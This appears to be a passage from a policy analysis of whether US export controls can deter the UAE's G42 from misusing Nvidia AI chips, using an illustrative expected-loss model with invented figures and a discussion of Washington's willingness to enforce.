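The law can also restrict the use of chips already installed. A general prohibition in the export regulations forbids people to use, store, sell or service an item if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. Under Part 750, a licence obtained with false statements is void from the day it was issued. If G42 had lied about its customers in the papers supporting its 2025 licence, every chip delivered under that licence could turn out to have been exported illegally. Nvidia's engineers would then need BIS's permission to repair those chips.

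BIS has been reluctant to use this power aggressively. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence for AI chips even when they operate in countries such as the UAE. But it allowed genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules to keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice", according to Mondaq. Switching off a working data centre would also have hurt innocent customers.

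Installed chips are easiest to control when an American company runs them. If BIS ordered Microsoft to stop using a cluster in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft would almost certainly obey. G42 might also obey, to protect its future purchases and its relationships with American partners, but BIS would have less leverage over it as more of the chips arrived.

### When cheating pays

A buyer that cares only about money will keep its promises while

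*p* × *q* × *V* > *G*

*p* is the chance that BIS detects cheating, and *q* is the chance that it then cuts off deliveries. *V* is the value to the buyer of the undelivered batches, and *G* is what the buyer gains by cheating. The left side is the buyer's expected loss.

This example uses invented figures and the four batches of the illustrative schedule to show how the condition works. Suppose G42 makes a profit of $15,000 on each chip over its working life, about a fifth of the cost of the chip and its share of the data centre, based on Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. A barred customer offers to rent 5,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour more than anyone else would pay. G42 would gain 5,000 × 8,760 hours × $2, or about $88 million. BIS has a 30% chance of finding out and a 50% chance of acting if it does, so the chance of punishment is 15%.

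| After delivery of | Chips still to come | Their value to G42 | Expected loss from cheating | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 125,000 | $1,875 million | $281 million | $88 million |
| Batch 2 | 90,000 | $1,350 million | $203 million | $88 million |
| Batch 3 | 40,000 | $600 million | $90 million | $88 million |
| Batch 4 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $88 million |

G42 would be foolish to accept the offer after the first batch, but it would have almost nothing to lose by accepting after the third. Once the fourth arrives, even perfect detection and certain punishment wouldn't deter G42 if the only punishment was withholding future batches.

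G42's temptation to cheat may also grow as it gets more chips. Hiding 5,000 of 35,000 chips means hiding one seventh of them. One seventh of 120,000 chips would be about 17,000, and renting those out would bring in an extra $300 million. G42's expected loss would still be only $90 million, so it would then cheat before the last batch.

A credible threat from BIS of a fine of nearly $600 million could deter violations even after the last delivery, because a 15% chance of paying it would cancel out the $88 million gain. BIS would have to be able to collect the fine, perhaps from G42's investments in the United States.

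Replacement chips could help too. If chips last four years, a buyer with 160,000 of them needs 40,000 new ones each year to keep its data centres up to date. At the same profit per chip, a year of replacements is worth $600 million to G42, as much as the fourth batch. So there may never be a last batch, provided BIS keeps the power to refuse replacements and the buyer can't get good chips from Huawei instead.

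The calculation leaves out a lot, including political motives. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he might refuse a profitable deal to protect the military relationship with Washington, or accept an unprofitable one to get something from Beijing.

### Would Washington act?

The hardest number to estimate is *q*, the chance that officials would act on what they found. BIS has broad enough legal powers to act. Just Security argued in July that the new rule reduced the US government's visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. It is right about visibility, but the loss of authority is smaller than it looks, because BIS can still write to Nvidia or amend the list. Officials no longer routinely receive applications that need their approval, so an official who wants to intervene has to start the process and take responsibility for it.

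That official would face strong pressure to take no action. Stopping a batch of 35,000 chips would hold up about $2.7 billion of equipment and buildings, based on Epoch AI's cost figures. Nvidia and the server makers would have to find other buyers, which might be easy during a shortage. OpenAI would find it harder to replace a half-finished cluster. The UAE could also slow its investments in American data centres.

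The administration was willing to annoy the Emiratis and Nvidia with the 2025 delay because it badly wanted investment. That doesn't show it would do the same over a missing server rack, since pursuing one would bring no money or jobs to the United States.

The 2026 easing is more worrying for enforcement because it partly rewarded the UAE's support in the Iran war. Emirati officials had pointed to India, which gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran doesn't show that a country can keep a data centre secure. If military help can get a country more access to chips, it could also lead the US to overlook a failed check, especially while American forces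 need Emirati cooperation.

The November rule is evidence in the other direction, since it tightened controls only four months after the easing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the timing to a scandal over $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company suspected of passing chips to China. Washington can evidently act fast when a possible breach becomes a public embarrassment. But the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote that rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so a BIS officer who found a problem in Abu Dhabi might need them to support a response, or at least not to object.

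There is no public case of the United States stopping AI chip deliveries to a Gulf buyer because of a breach. The closest precedents are minor. FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List* reported that four of the fifty parties BIS added were in the UAE, but that case had nothing to do with AI chips. Buyers may have complied with the rules, or BIS may have handled problems quietly. It is also quite possible that nobody has looked hard enough, given how few chips had arrived by mid-2026.

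G42 has to estimate *q* itself, and this record would do little to deter it. If it thought BIS would act on one breach in five instead of one in two, the chance of punishment in the example would fall from 15% to 6%. Its expected loss would be about $113 million after the first batch and $81 million after the second. Cheating would then be profitable with 90,000 chips still to come.

The new Congress could raise that estimate. Just Security says the July decision may be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes, and Democrats will control the committees from January 2027. They can demand inspection results and embarrass the administration if it ignores a bad one. But they can't easily force BIS to stop a shipment without passing a law, which the president could veto. The administration must decide by April 6 whether G42 keeps its approval, and it could use that decision to set out,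 for the first time, what would make G42 lose it.
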